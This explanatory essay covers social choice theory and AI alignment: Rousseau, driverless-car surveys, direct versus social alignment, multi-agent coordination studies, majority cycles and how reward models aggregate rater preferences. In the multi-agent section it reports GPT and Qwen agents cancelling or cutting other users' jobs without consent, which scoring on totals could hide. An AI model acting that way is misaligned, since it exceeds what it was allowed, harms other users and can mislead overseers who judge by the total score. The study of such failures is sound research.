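Jean-Jacques Rousseau drew a related contrast two centuries earlier in *The Social Contract* (1762), in the chapter *Whether the General Will Is Fallible*. The will of all is the sum of what people want for themselves, while the general will concerns only the common interest. The same person can have both private wants and the general will. Later in the book, Rousseau writes that a man who sells his vote still has the general will in him and merely evades it.

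Harsanyi built moral preferences out of everyone's personal ones. Rousseau thought the people could be wrong about the common interest, which makes his general will closer to a collective judgement than to a collective preference. He believed that well-informed citizens who voted without consulting each other would always find the general will, because their private interests would cancel out. Factions would undermine this, since people who vote as a bloc in effect cast a single vote.

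### What people want from driverless cars

In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) measured how far personal and moral preferences can diverge. They ran six online surveys of US residents about driverless cars that must either kill pedestrians or sacrifice their passenger. In the first survey, 76% of 182 participants said it would be more moral for the car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. The researchers also asked how cars should be programmed, on a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise deaths), and the median answer was 85. Approval depended on how many pedestrians would be saved. In another survey, only 23% approved of the sacrifice when it would save one pedestrian.

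Harsanyi's thought experiment supports the majority's view. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the eleven people has a 1 in 11 chance of dying if the car swerves and a 10 in 11 chance if it doesn't. But a person buying a car expects to be the passenger, who dies if it swerves.

When 259 participants imagined riding with somebody else, such as a family member, they still rated it as moral for a car to sacrifice its passengers to save others. But on a 100-point scale, their median likelihood of buying such a car was 19, compared with 50 for one that would protect them. In another survey, 267 people divided 100 points between different ways to program a car. Killing the passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for cars that other people would have, but 33 for a car to buy themselves. A manufacturer would therefore build cars that protect their passengers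 if it learned from sales, but cars that sacrifice them if it learned from moral surveys of the same customers.

A law could remove the temptation to let others buy the self-sacrificing cars, but participants' average support for one was below the midpoint of the scale in every scenario. In the last survey, the median likelihood of buying a driverless car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues point out that the law could therefore cause deaths by delaying safer cars. If driverless cars prevented 1,000 deaths a year and the sacrifice rule prevented ten more, a law that delayed the cars by one year would take a century to make up the loss.

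The surveys date from 2015, when hardly anybody had ridden in a self-driving car, and the researchers warned that the reluctance to buy one might not last. Participants made no real purchases, so the figures compare two kinds of stated preference rather than stated preferences with behaviour. The scenarios also made the deaths certain, whereas a real car would have to act on probabilities.

### Direct and social alignment

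A car that protects its passenger above everyone else does what its owner wants but puts other people at greater risk. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, call a system directly aligned if its goals are consistent with those of its operator, and socially aligned if they are consistent with those of society, taking into account the welfare of everyone the system affects. The two differ because of externalities, which are effects on people who have not agreed to them and are not compensated.

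The operator is whoever creates and controls the system, so a feed's operator is the company, not the user. Korinek and Balwit give the example of a developer whose recommender maximises engagement and also increases political polarisation. If the polarisation dismays him, the system has failed at direct alignment, because he gave it too narrow a goal. If he doesn't mind and changes nothing, the same program with the same effects is directly aligned but has failed at social alignment.

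A socially aligned system may still cause some harm to others. For example, most societies accept a company's AI taking customers from a competitor if the company competes lawfully. Ideally, the system would follow society's ranking of all the options, but no method of combining people's preferences guarantees a coherent ranking. Korinek and Balwit therefore settle for a partial ranking, under which a system is socially aligned if it never contradicts judgements that people generally share, such as that it is better to save lives. Where people disagree, they may still agree to let each operator choose, or they may need political institutions to decide.

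This makes social alignment achievable but leaves the most disputed cases unresolved. Larger groups also tend to agree on less, so a standard that works for a club may offer little guidance for a system used by a whole country. A well-meaning operator could fill the gaps by guessing what society wants, but Korinek and Balwit warn that a supposed altruist who guesses wrong becomes a dictator.

### One agent for everyone or one each

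Many people now have agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks for them, and one user's agent may need the same resources as another's. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, expected that assistants might fail to coordinate, but also that they might find common ground that people had missed. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested this with five models and 77 scenarios in four settings:

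- researchers share an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs;
- programmers need their code changes tested and merged before a deadline;
- urgent patients need appointments at a fully booked clinic, which has to move other patients to make room;
- friends or colleagues place a group order for food or make a joint booking.

In some runs, a single coordinator agent served all the users. In others, each user had a separate agent, with or without a way to message the other agents. The researchers then scored the result for the group. For the computing budget, the score was the value of the finished jobs as a share of the best achievable total. The two Claude models averaged as follows.

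| Arrangement | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent for everyone | 64% | 32% |
| One agent per user, with messages | 30% | 12% |
| One agent per user, without messages | 7% | 2% |

Messages helped a good deal with the computing budget but not at the clinic, where the agents could already read shared patient notes. For four of the five models, clinic teams did at least as well without messages as with them. With Claude Opus 5, they succeeded in 81.0% of cases without messages and 69.5% with them. A case counted as a success only if the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one.

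In the group orders and bookings, one user had a particular request, such as wanting only a side dish. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as a team that could exchange messages. The users' agents sent the request to the agent placing the order in 94–99% of completed runs, but it entered that agent's working context before the agent ordered in only 47–67%. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 runs and blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, the agent honoured the request in 73% of them, compared with 46% when they reran them unchanged.

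Only a minority of these failures came from agents serving their own users too zealously. As the teams sharing a computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything at all fell from 66% to 10%, and the inactive agents served neither their users nor the group. However, GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually achieved a higher total than other runs of the same scenario, so a developer who looked only at the total could mistake the interference for good teamwork.

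Separate agents can also do better than a coordinator. When Paliskara and colleagues added a team lead and told it to rank jobs by value, Claude teams of four and eight users beat the coordinator. At the clinic, better instructions raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for the coordinator. But agents that meet in a shared workspace may have no common lead or instructions. Somebody also has to decide whose job matters most. In the experiments, the researchers assigned each job a value based on the urgency its user described, but real users might dispute those values.

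### Agents that all react alike

Agents built on the same model may also respond to the same news in the same way. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 agents running on GPT-5.4 mini choose each day between two identical roads. If n of the N drivers take a road, the trip takes

20 + 80 × n/N minutes

An even split gives everybody a 60-minute trip, and if all the drivers take the same road, the trip takes 100 minutes.

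When a daily message told the agents which road had been less crowded the day before, their trips averaged 64 minutes. The average rose to 95 minutes after the researchers added a sentence warning that many drivers were expected to see the message and switch, so the road might become congested. About 96% of the agents crowded onto one road, and the pattern lasted for all 100 rounds. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, a trip on the crowded road takes 95.2 minutes, but an agent that switched alone to the other road would have needed only 26.4 minutes.

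In the driverless-car surveys, what was best for the buyer conflicted with what was best for everyone. There was no such conflict on these roads, because an agent that switched would have saved its user over an hour and slightly reduced the average travel time. The agents' reasons often mentioned other drivers switching, but hardly any did. Rousseau's point about factions applies here because fifty agents that react alike add little more variety than one.

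Groups of 20 people stayed close to balance, averaging about 62 minutes both with the warning and with a plain report of the previous day's travel times. This may be because some people usually took the recommended road and others usually avoided it. Giving agents a mix of messages also brought them closer to balance. Groups of 20 agents averaged 71 minutes when all got only travel times, 95 when all got the warning, and 65 when five got the warning and the rest got travel times.

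The researchers also put people and agents on the same roads. With 15 agents and 5 people, the people learned to take the road the agents avoided. The people averaged 44 minutes, the agents 80, and the whole group 71. If the agents had been travelling for clients, the clients would have been worse off for delegating.

The size of the effect varied by model. The warning added only about 3 minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. With reasoning on, GPT-5.4 mini averaged 70–75 minutes under the warning. But the newer GPT-6 Luna crowded onto one road at its default reasoning setting even without the warning. All the agents were prompted to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged them to avoid the emptier road.

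### Consistent members, inconsistent group

More variety would have helped the agents on the roads, but it causes a problem when a group has to answer several connected questions. Suppose three moderators must remove a post if it is both false and harmful, and otherwise leave it up.

| | Is it false? | Is it harmful? | Should we remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | No |
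| Member 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member has applied the rule correctly, but the group decides by majority vote that the post is false, that it is harmful and that it should not be removed. This breaks the rule, which requires removing posts that are both false and harmful. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had noticed it earlier in courts with several judges.

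The moderators could decide by conclusion, counting only the votes on removal, and the post would stay up. Or they could decide by premises, voting on whether it is false and whether it is harmful and then applying the rule, and the post would come down. Deciding by premises can even produce a result that every voter opposes. In one of List and Pettit's examples, three workers consider giving up a pay rise to fund a safety device. They agree that they should do it only if the danger is serious, the device works and they can bear the loss. Each worker accepts a different two of the three premises, so all three workers oppose giving up the rise. But each premise passes by two votes to one, so deciding by premises would have them give it up.

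A company can make this choice without noticing when it trains its moderation system. It decides by premises if it trains one model on raters' majority answers about falsehood and another on their majority answers about harm, then removes posts that both models flag. It decides by conclusion if it trains a single model on answers to "should we remove it?" If three raters each answered the questions about falsehood and harm at random, the two methods would disagree for 6 of the 64 possible combinations of answers, or about 9% of posts. Real raters' answers are not random, so the actual rate could be higher or lower.

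Deciding by premises gives the group a reason it can state and apply to the next case. But it invites strategic voting. Member 2 thinks the post is false but wants it to stay up, and could get that result by voting that it is true. (Which method is more likely to reach the right answer is a separate question.)

List and Pettit prove that no other voting method solves the problem if it has to meet three conditions:

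- Universal domain: the method works for every combination of views, as long as each member's own views are consistent and complete and include whatever follows from them.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference which member holds which view.
- Systematicity: the group's answer to a question depends only on the members' answers to that question, and in the same way for every question.

According to the theorem, no method meeting these conditions can guarantee that the group answers every question, never contradicts itself and accepts whatever follows from its answers. The moderators' votes are enough to prove this for a group of three. Under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of votes for a statement can matter. The statements "the post is false", "the post is harmful" and "the post is not both false and harmful" each have two votes. If two votes are enough, the group accepts all three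 statements, which cannot all be true. If two votes are not enough, the group accepts none of them, so to answer every question it has to accept that the post is both false and harmful. It follows that the post is false, which the group did not accept.

A group that wants consistent views therefore has to give something up. Deciding by premises gives up systematicity, because the group votes on some questions and derives the answers to others. Letting a chairperson decide gives up anonymity. Discussion may bring the members' views closer together, so that the method no longer has to handle every combination of views. Majority voting produces consistent views if the number of members is odd and they can be lined up so that, on every question, all those who say yes are on one side of all those who say no. The group's views are then those of the member in the middle.

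Simpler rules also help. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (Grandi, 2018) shows that majority voting can't break a rule that is equivalent to a set of restrictions that each involve at most two answers. Moderators who remove a post exactly when it is false face no dilemma. If one majority found a post false and another voted to keep it, at least one member would be in both majorities and have broken the rule. When a rule ties three answers together, as the one about falsehood and harm does, the three majorities need not have any member in common. Majority votes that rank three options in a circle have the same structure.

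Contradictions can also build up over time. List and Pettit imagine a party that votes to cut taxes in January and to spend more on defence in June, then has to decide in September whether to cut other spending. A system that learns a community's policies from separate polls over a year could likewise end up with incompatible commitments.

### Preferences about other people's private choices

Some decisions may not be the majority's to make, even when its views are consistent. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, gives the examples of what colour somebody paints their walls and whether they sleep on their back or their belly. Society should leave such choices to the individual, even if most people have a preference about them. Sen then shows that protecting private choices can conflict with the principle that society should prefer one outcome to another if everybody does,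 which seems hard to reject.

Sen's example involves two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Futility Closet's *The Liberal Paradox* (2020) gives their preferences, from best to worst:

- Prude: nobody reads it, Prude reads it, Lewd reads it.
- Lewd: Prude reads it, Lewd reads it, nobody reads it.

In Sen's example, either Lewd reads a book, Prude reads it, or nobody does. Lewd would rather read it than have nobody read it, while Prude would rather nobody read it than read it. If society treats each of these choices as a private matter and respects it, society ranks "Lewd reads it" above "nobody reads it", and "nobody reads it" above "Prude reads it". But both of them prefer "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it", so the ranking is circular. Whichever outcome society picks, it overrides either somebody's private choice or a preference that both people share. Sen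 proves that no rule can respect every unanimous preference, give at least two people the final say over even one private matter each, and still pick an outcome whatever people want.

Developers who train a system on many people's ratings face a similar problem. A rater usually judges an answer to somebody else's request. A low rating for explicit fiction may mean that the rater wouldn't want to read it, or thinks nobody should. Suppose one of 100 users would gain 10 units of utility from an assistant that writes such fiction, and each of the others would lose 0.2 just from knowing that it does. The others would lose 19.8 in total, so an assistant that maximises average utility would refuse, even though they would never have to see the fiction.

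Prude and Lewd could make a deal in which Prude reads the book and Lewd doesn't, which both would prefer to Lewd reading it. But somebody would have to check that Prude was really reading, which is a worse intrusion than the one the deal was meant to settle. Another answer is for people to agree first on which private choices each individual has a right to make. Other people's preferences about those choices then don't count against that right. Korinek and Balwit likewise see rights as a way for a society to act on what its members agree about while leaving room for disagreement elsewhere.

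For AI assistants, this would let a majority set rules for what one user's assistant does to other people, such as taking a clinic appointment or cancelling another user's job. The user would decide how blunt the assistant is, whether it discusses religion and what fiction it writes. Sen's theorem doesn't define where private matters end, and people can often describe something they merely dislike as a harm. An assistant that strengthens a user's belief in a conspiracy may affect only that user, or also the neighbours the user comes to suspect. Protecting private choices can also lead to an outcome that everyone likes less than an alternative. If Prude and Lewd each decide for themselves, Lewd reads the book and Prude doesn't, though both would have preferred that Prude read it and Lewd didn't.

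## How training turns many people's preferences into one objective

Standard training fits one reward model to all the raters' comparisons, so when raters disagree, the model's scores determine which response is preferred. Social choice theory can show which rule this process implicitly uses to combine preferences and where that rule fails.

### Majority cycles and Arrow's theorem

An obvious way to settle a disagreement is to check, for each pair of answers, which one most raters prefer. Suppose three raters rank answers a, b and c as follows, from best to worst:

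- Rater 1: a, b, c
- Rater 2: b, c, a
- Rater 3: c, a, b

Two of the three raters prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a. Each rater is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle, much as the three moderators' majorities contradicted their own rule. Whichever answer the group picks, most of its members would prefer another.

Kenneth Arrow showed in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) that the trouble goes beyond majority voting. Take any rule that turns every possible combination of individual rankings, of three or more options, into a group ranking without circles. Arrow proved that such a rule can't meet all of these conditions:

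- Unanimity: if everybody prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- Independence: the group's ranking of two options depends only on how the members rank those two, and not on where they put a third.
- No dictator: there is no member whose preferences the group follows whatever the others want.

A reward model's ranking never contains cycles, because its scores are numbers. Avoiding cycles requires giving up some other desirable property. In the simplest case that property is independence, so the ranking of two options can depend on which other options they are compared with.

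### Reward models rank by Borda score

Suppose 60% of raters rank answer a over b over c, and 40% rank b over c over a. The Borda count, a voting rule, gives an answer 2 points for each first place, 1 for each second place and 0 for each last place. Answer b averages 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4 points, a averages 1.2 and c averages 0.4. So b wins, although 60% of raters prefer a to b. Halving the points gives each answer's Borda score, which is the share of comparisons with other answers that it wins across the population: 0.7 for b, 0.6 for a and 0.2 for c.

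Fitting a Bradley–Terry reward model to these raters produces the same order. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof for an ideal case, in which comparisons are unlimited, raters see pairs drawn at random from one pool of answers, and the model can give each answer any score it likes. Imagine raising one answer's reward slightly. The penalty falls for the comparisons that the answer won and rises for those it lost. For each answer, the slope of the penalty is proportional to

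predicted share of wins − actual share of wins

At the best fit every slope is zero, so the predicted share of wins equals the actual share, which is the Borda score. A higher reward means a higher predicted chance of winning against any opponent, and so a higher predicted share overall. The rewards therefore have the same order as the Borda scores. Ernst Zermelo published the key equation in a 1929 paper on scoring tournaments.

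In the example, the best fit sets the rewards at 0.31 for b, 0 for a and −1.24 for c.

| Comparison | Actual result | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| b against a | b wins 40% | b wins 58% |
| b against c | b wins 100% | b wins 82% |
| a against c | a wins 60% | a wins 78% |

The predictions give each answer the right average win rate, with b winning 70% overall in both columns, but all three individual predictions are wrong, and the first has the wrong winner. More data would not help, because no set of three scores can reproduce those percentages. Reinforcement learning then magnifies the error. If the starting model gives the three answers equally often and developers optimize strongly, multiplying each answer's probability by exp(10 × reward), the trained assistant gives b about 95% of the time.

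The result also depends on c, even though no rater ranks it first. Answer b leads because every rater prefers it to c. If the developers had left c out, a would have beaten b by 60 to 40. This is the failure of independence, and it gives whoever chooses the answers shown to raters some control over what the assistant learns.

There is still a case for b, because everyone ranks it first or second, while 40% of raters rank a last. Borda scores favour answers that nearly everybody accepts over answers that some people love and others hate, which is often what people want from a shared assistant. Critics reply that this rewards bland answers.

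Small changes in how developers handle the data can change which answer wins. Many developers ask several raters about each pair, keep only the majority's answer and discard the rest as noise. As Halpern and colleagues point out, this changes the voting rule to Copeland's, which ranks answers by the number of majority contests they win. Answer a now wins two contests, b one and c none, so a becomes the winner.

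### What rankings leave out

Whether a or b should win depends on how strongly people prefer one to the other. Here are two populations with the same rankings as before but different utilities.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First population** | | | |
| 60% of people | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 40% of people | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average utility | 0.6 | 0.94 | 0.2 |
| **Second population** | | | |
| 60% of people | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
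| 40% of people | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Average utility | 0.6 | 0.14 | 0.04 |

In the first population, b is better on average because the majority likes it almost as much as a. In the second, a is far better. A method that uses only the rankings must give the same result for both, so it gets at least one wrong. Borda picks b, which gives the second population 77% less utility than a would. Majority rule picks a, which gives the first population 36% less than b would.

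Real raters are somewhat inconsistent, which helps here because the more strongly someone prefers a, the less often they pick b. The percentages therefore carry some information about strength of preference. Suppose people choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, and pick the worst possible answer over the best possible one 1% of the time. Then a beats b in 37% of comparisons in the first population and 70% in the second, so enough comparisons would distinguish the two populations.

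This information is incomplete, though, because choice probabilities level off as preferences get stronger. If a person already picks option a 99% of the time, caring twice as much about it would raise that rate by less than one percentage point.

### Distortion

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how much those gaps can reduce utility. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility the method achieves. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and the worst case is taken over all possible populations. A method with a distortion of 2 always achieves at least half of the best achievable average utility.

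The bounds depend on a number β, which multiplies the difference between two answers' utilities in the Bradley–Terry formula for each person's choices. This β measures how decisive people are and is unrelated to the β that sets how strongly training optimizes its objective. When β is 4.6, a person comparing the best possible answer with the worst picks the worst 1% of the time. When β is 10, they make that mistake about once in 22,000 comparisons. More decisive people make fewer mistakes, but their choices reveal less about how strongly they prefer one answer to the other.

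Some loss is unavoidable, as the following population shows. About 19% of users value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0. The remaining 81% value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. With β at 4.6, the first group picks the special answer over any other 99% of the time and the second group does so 39% of the time, for an overall rate of 50%. The other answers also tie with one another, so the percentages cannot be used to identify the special answer. The special answer has an average utility of 0.19, while each of the others averages 0.08. If there are many answers, a method that has to guess will nearly always pick one worth less than half as much as the special answer.

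Making the second group's preference weaker, and shrinking the first group to match, pushes the ratio up towards

(β/2) × (1 + exp(−β))/(1 − exp(−β))

This bound on distortion is 2.34 when β is 4.6, and very close to β/2 when β is large. Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a lower distortion if each user supplies one comparison.

Standard training does worse than this minimum. If nothing limits how far the assistant may drift from its starting point, training produces an assistant that always gives the answer with the highest Borda score. Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion is then at most the square of the minimum, or about 5.5 when β is 4.6. For large β, the distortion is at least about β, which is twice the minimum.

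In practice, developers limit how far the model drifts during training, and the worst case is then much worse. Suppose 96% of users value answer z at 1, x at 0.2 and y at 0, while the other 4% value y at 1 and the rest at 0. The average utilities are 0.96 for z, 0.19 for x and 0.04 for y. Users who compare x and y directly prefer x 69% of the time. But suppose raters see z 100 times as often as x or y. The reward model then learns about x and y almost entirely from comparisons with z. Both nearly always lose, but y wins 4.9% of the time and x only 4.4%, because y's few supporters strongly prefer it, so the reward model ranks y above x.

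That mistake would be harmless if the assistant could give z. But if the starting model hardly ever produces z, and training has to keep the assistant close to that model, the only real choice is between x and y. Training picks y, which is worth about a fifth as much as x. Gölz and colleagues prove that such losses can grow exponentially with β. If developers don't draw each answer in a pair independently from the same pool, there is no limit on how large the losses can be.

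The example depends on raters comparing answers that the assistant would rarely write. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues trace the exponential losses to this mismatch. They show that when standard training is modified to cap extreme rewards, its distortion in a representative case grows roughly as β × B, where B bounds the logarithm of the ratio between how often an answer appears in the comparison data and how often the starting model gives it. When the two frequencies match, standard training comes within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee. This suggests that having raters compare answers from the model about to be trained would be a fairly easy precaution.

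### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

Other methods work directly with the comparisons, without scores. Imagine a game in which two players each name an answer, and a random member of the population picks the one they prefer. Players may choose their answers at random, with any probabilities. A maximal lottery is a choice of probabilities that wins at least half the time on average, whatever the opponent does. With the three raters whose majority preferences form a cycle, it gives each answer a third of the time, as in rock, paper, scissors. In the 60/40 example with perfectly consistent raters, it always gives answer a, because a beats both other answers.

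Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies the same idea to a language model. Developers train a model to predict which of two answers people will prefer. They then train the assistant to write answers that this model predicts people will prefer to those from other versions of the assistant. As in standard training, they penalize the assistant for drifting from the starting model.

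Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning achieves the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee from one comparison per user. The Nash solution wins at least half its comparisons against every rival, including the assistant that would give users the highest average utility. They then bound the curve that connects utilities with choice probabilities between two straight lines. This shows that if an assistant at least ties with a rival, its average utility can't be lower than the rival's by more than the factor given above. The guarantee holds regardless of how the developers choose the pairs or how tightly they limit drift.

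| Limit on drift | Standard training | Nash learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | Between about β and a multiple of β², for large β | About β/2, the minimum |
| Tight enough to matter | Can grow exponentially with β, or without limit for some ways of choosing pairs | About β/2, the minimum |

The guarantee concerns the worst case, so Nash learning won't do better for every population. With perfectly consistent raters, it picks a in both versions of the 60/40 example, although b is better in the first. It also doesn't protect minorities. If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% another, and nothing limits drift, it gives the majority's answer every time. When majority preferences form a cycle, users have to accept that the assistant may answer the same question differently on different days. Nash learning also needs a model that can predict which of any two answers people would prefer, which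 is more to learn than one score per answer.

### Near-duplicate answers

Raters usually compare answers from language models, which often make the same point in many wordings. Developers learn almost nothing new about people's preferences from these near-copies, but adding them changes the Borda scores.

If we add three paraphrases of b to the 60/40 example, and raters split evenly between any two versions of b, answer a still wins 60% of its comparisons. Each version of b wins 40% against a, 100% against c and 50% against each of the other three versions, for an average of 58%, so a now comes first. The paraphrases hurt b because its lead came from beating c, and c now makes up a smaller share of its comparisons.

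Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that standard reward learning has this weakness even when developers have plenty of comparisons for every pair of answers. They fix it by giving near-copies less weight. Their method places all possible answers on a map, with similar ones close together, and weights each answer in the data by the share of the map that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data. In one of their examples, answers at three corners of a square have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. When a near-copy of the third answer is added, the two have a combined weight of 0.42, while the others drop only to 0.34 and 0.24. Procaccia and colleagues prove that with these weights, adding a close enough copy hardly changes any reward.

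Procaccia and colleagues also tried the weighted method on descriptions of Paris. The language model GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three kinds of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. A standard reward model scored romance highest, but it scored art highest after the researchers added near-duplicates. The rewards from the weighted method stayed about the same. The raters were simulated and the duplicates were deliberate, so the experiment illustrates the problem but doesn't show how often it arises in real training data.

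The repair needs a good measure of similarity. "Take this tablet with food" and "take this tablet without food" look alike, and a poor measure would treat them as two versions of one answer. Developers still have to decide which differences matter. Maximal lotteries don't entirely avoid this problem either. Adding an exact copy of an answer doesn't change them, but according to Halpern and colleagues, adding an almost exact copy can.

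### Ranking against a unanimous preference

The Borda result assumes that the model can score each answer separately. A real reward model must score answers it has never seen, so it uses the same internal weights for all of them, and changing one answer's score changes others too. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, show that such a model can rank one answer below another even when every rater prefers the first.

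A small example based on their construction shows how. Suppose the model describes each answer by two features, frankness and clarity, and computes its reward as a weighted sum of them. Of the raters, 60% value frankness and clarity equally. The other 40% dislike frankness and don't care about clarity. They compare three answers:

| | Frankness | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Answer 2 | 1 | 1 |
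| Answer 3 | 0 | 0 |

The majority ranks the three answers 1, 2, 3 and the minority ranks them 3, 2, 1, so every pair splits 60 to 40. The best fit spaces the rewards evenly. Frankness alone can produce that spacing, so the model gives frankness a weight of 0.27 and clarity a weight of zero.

Now we add a near-copy of each answer. The copy of answer 3 is 0.005 less frank and 0.01 clearer. Everyone prefers this copy to the original, the majority because the gain in clarity outweighs the loss of frankness, and the minority because it is less frank. But the trained model gives frankness a positive weight and clarity almost none, so it scores the copy lower. The comparisons on which everyone agrees pull the weights in the right direction, but only very weakly, because the answers being compared are so alike.

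Using a more flexible model does not by itself guarantee that training will preserve a unanimous preference. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) construct cases where the best-fitting model still reverses one, both for polynomials of any fixed degree and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width above one. They suspect the same is true of transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, but have not proved it.

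Thousands of raters rarely all agree, but Hollender and Kraiczy argue that unanimity matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles. Some companies have a model compare answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and then train on the results. A reward model that ignores unanimity could give a higher score to an answer that is worse on all three.

One of two proposed repairs, from Ge and colleagues, builds the ranking from the top down. It gives first place to the answer that wins the most majority contests among those that some set of feature weights could put first, then fills each later place the same way. It rules out any ranking that reverses a unanimous preference. Developers need to know which answer the majority prefers in each pair and whether everyone agrees. However, the rule was designed to get the order right and doesn't estimate how far apart the rewards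 should be, which matters once reinforcement learning starts to magnify the gaps.

Hollender and Kraiczy keep the usual training method but change the data. They prove that a weighted-sum reward model respects unanimity if the comparisons cover every way two answers can differ, each equally often, and all the differences are the same size. In the example, raters would have to see many more pairs in which one answer is clearer but less frank. Developers can easily rescale the differences to the same size, but covering every kind of difference may require more comparisons.

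### Theorems and deployed assistants

Most of these results show that a method fails for some possible population. They leave open whether any particular company's raters form such a population. Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical and that they didn't set out to outperform existing methods. The theorems also cover only reward learning, which companies combine with other kinds of training.

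Measuring a deployed assistant's distortion would be difficult because it requires knowing its users' utilities, which the comparisons don't reveal. There is some evidence that pooling works tolerably well. In PRISM-X, participants picked the model trained on everyone's pooled ratings more often than the generic one. We would expect this if pooled training usually helps people who disagree, though counting favourites doesn't measure average utility.

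Halpern and colleagues also cite studies in which training on preferences reduced the variety of models' answers. This fits the theory, since strong optimisation turns a small lead in reward into a large lead in probability. But the loss of variety could come from the optimisation itself, in which case it would occur even if all the raters agreed.

The same mathematics applies to at least one public ranking, Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two anonymous AI models and the site ranks the models by fitting a single Bradley–Terry model to everyone's choices. Gölz and colleagues point out that the model at the top could be much less useful on average than one further down, though they don't establish that the ranking is wrong. Their limit on the gap in usefulness assumes a more regular way of choosing pairs, so they are particularly concerned that the site shows new and highly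 ranked models more often.

### Asking each person twice

If each person compares two answers only once, we can't tell an indifferent population from a bitterly divided one. The result is 50 to 50 whether everyone is indifferent or half the people love one answer and half love the other.

A second comparison from each user helps because it shows which opinions go together. In the earlier example, 19% of users loved one special answer and every pair was tied. If each of those users compares the special answer with two others, and the random element in one choice doesn't affect the next, each comparison on its own still splits evenly. But the two together break the tie, because the special answer wins both for 31% of users, while any other answer wins both of its comparisons for only 25%. The special answer does better because its fans pick it almost every time.

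Halpern and colleagues describe two recent proofs of a more general result. Two comparisons per person are enough to work out what types of people a population contains and how common each type is, under fairly mild conditions on how preferences depend on the features of answers. Other researchers get similar results by asking people to pick the best of three answers. The time a person takes to choose may also help, since it can indicate how strong the preference is.

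This repair takes less effort than most, but developers have to record which comparisons came from the same person and keep those records through training. The proofs also assume unlimited data and a correct model of how people choose. With real raters, a tendency to pick the longer answer would also link a person's two choices and could look like a strong preference.

### Protecting the worst off

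Once developers know how strongly people feel, they can aim for something other than the highest average. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer that gives everybody a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal. A rule that looks only at the worst-off person prefers the first answer, by 2 to 1. So does Nash welfare, which multiplies people's utilities together instead of adding them: for two people, 2 × 2 is 4, while 3 × 1 is only 3. (Nash welfare and Nash learning share a name because both go back to the mathematician John Nash, but they are different ideas.)

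Protecting the worst off can greatly reduce average utility. In the second version of the 60/40 example, answer a gives 40% of people nothing, while b gives everybody at least 0.1. A rule that maximizes the utility of the worst off picks b, which lowers average utility from 0.6 to 0.14. People would disagree about whether that loss is acceptable, and no number of comparisons can settle who is right.

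These rules also require more information from the data. To find the worst-off person, developers have to compare one person's utility with another's, and all the earlier objections to such comparisons apply. Nash welfare partly avoids this problem, because doubling one person's utilities doubles the product for every option and leaves the ranking unchanged. But it needs a zero point for each person, and Bradley–Terry utilities don't have one.

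Several teams have tried a more modest version that works with groups. Gölz and colleagues describe methods that sort raters into clusters with similar preferences, fit a reward model to each cluster, and train the assistant to do as well as possible for whichever cluster fares worst. The result depends on how developers group the raters. A small minority placed in a large cluster gets no protection. A cluster with extreme tastes can also make the assistant worse for everyone else.

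### Separate models for groups and individuals

Developers can also have the assistant give different answers to different groups. If it gives answer a to the 60% and answer b to the 40%, average utility is 1 in the first version of the example, compared with 0.94 for the best single answer, and 0.68 in the second version, compared with 0.6.

The assistant then needs to identify which kind of user it is responding to. Halpern and colleagues describe several methods for building such systems. Some fit a separate reward model to each group, defined by demographics or by patterns in people's choices. Another fits a small set of reward models whose combined votes reproduce the observed splits in people's preferences, without first sorting people into groups. To model individuals, developers usually assume that each person's tastes are a mixture of a few common components, and estimate that mixture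 from a handful of the person's choices.

If the assistant can't tell users apart, it can show several answers at once or pick one at random in proportion to its support. Picking at random preserves variety but can lower the average. In the first version of the example, giving everyone answer *a* 60% of the time and answer *b* 40% yields an average of 0.74, worse than always giving *b*.

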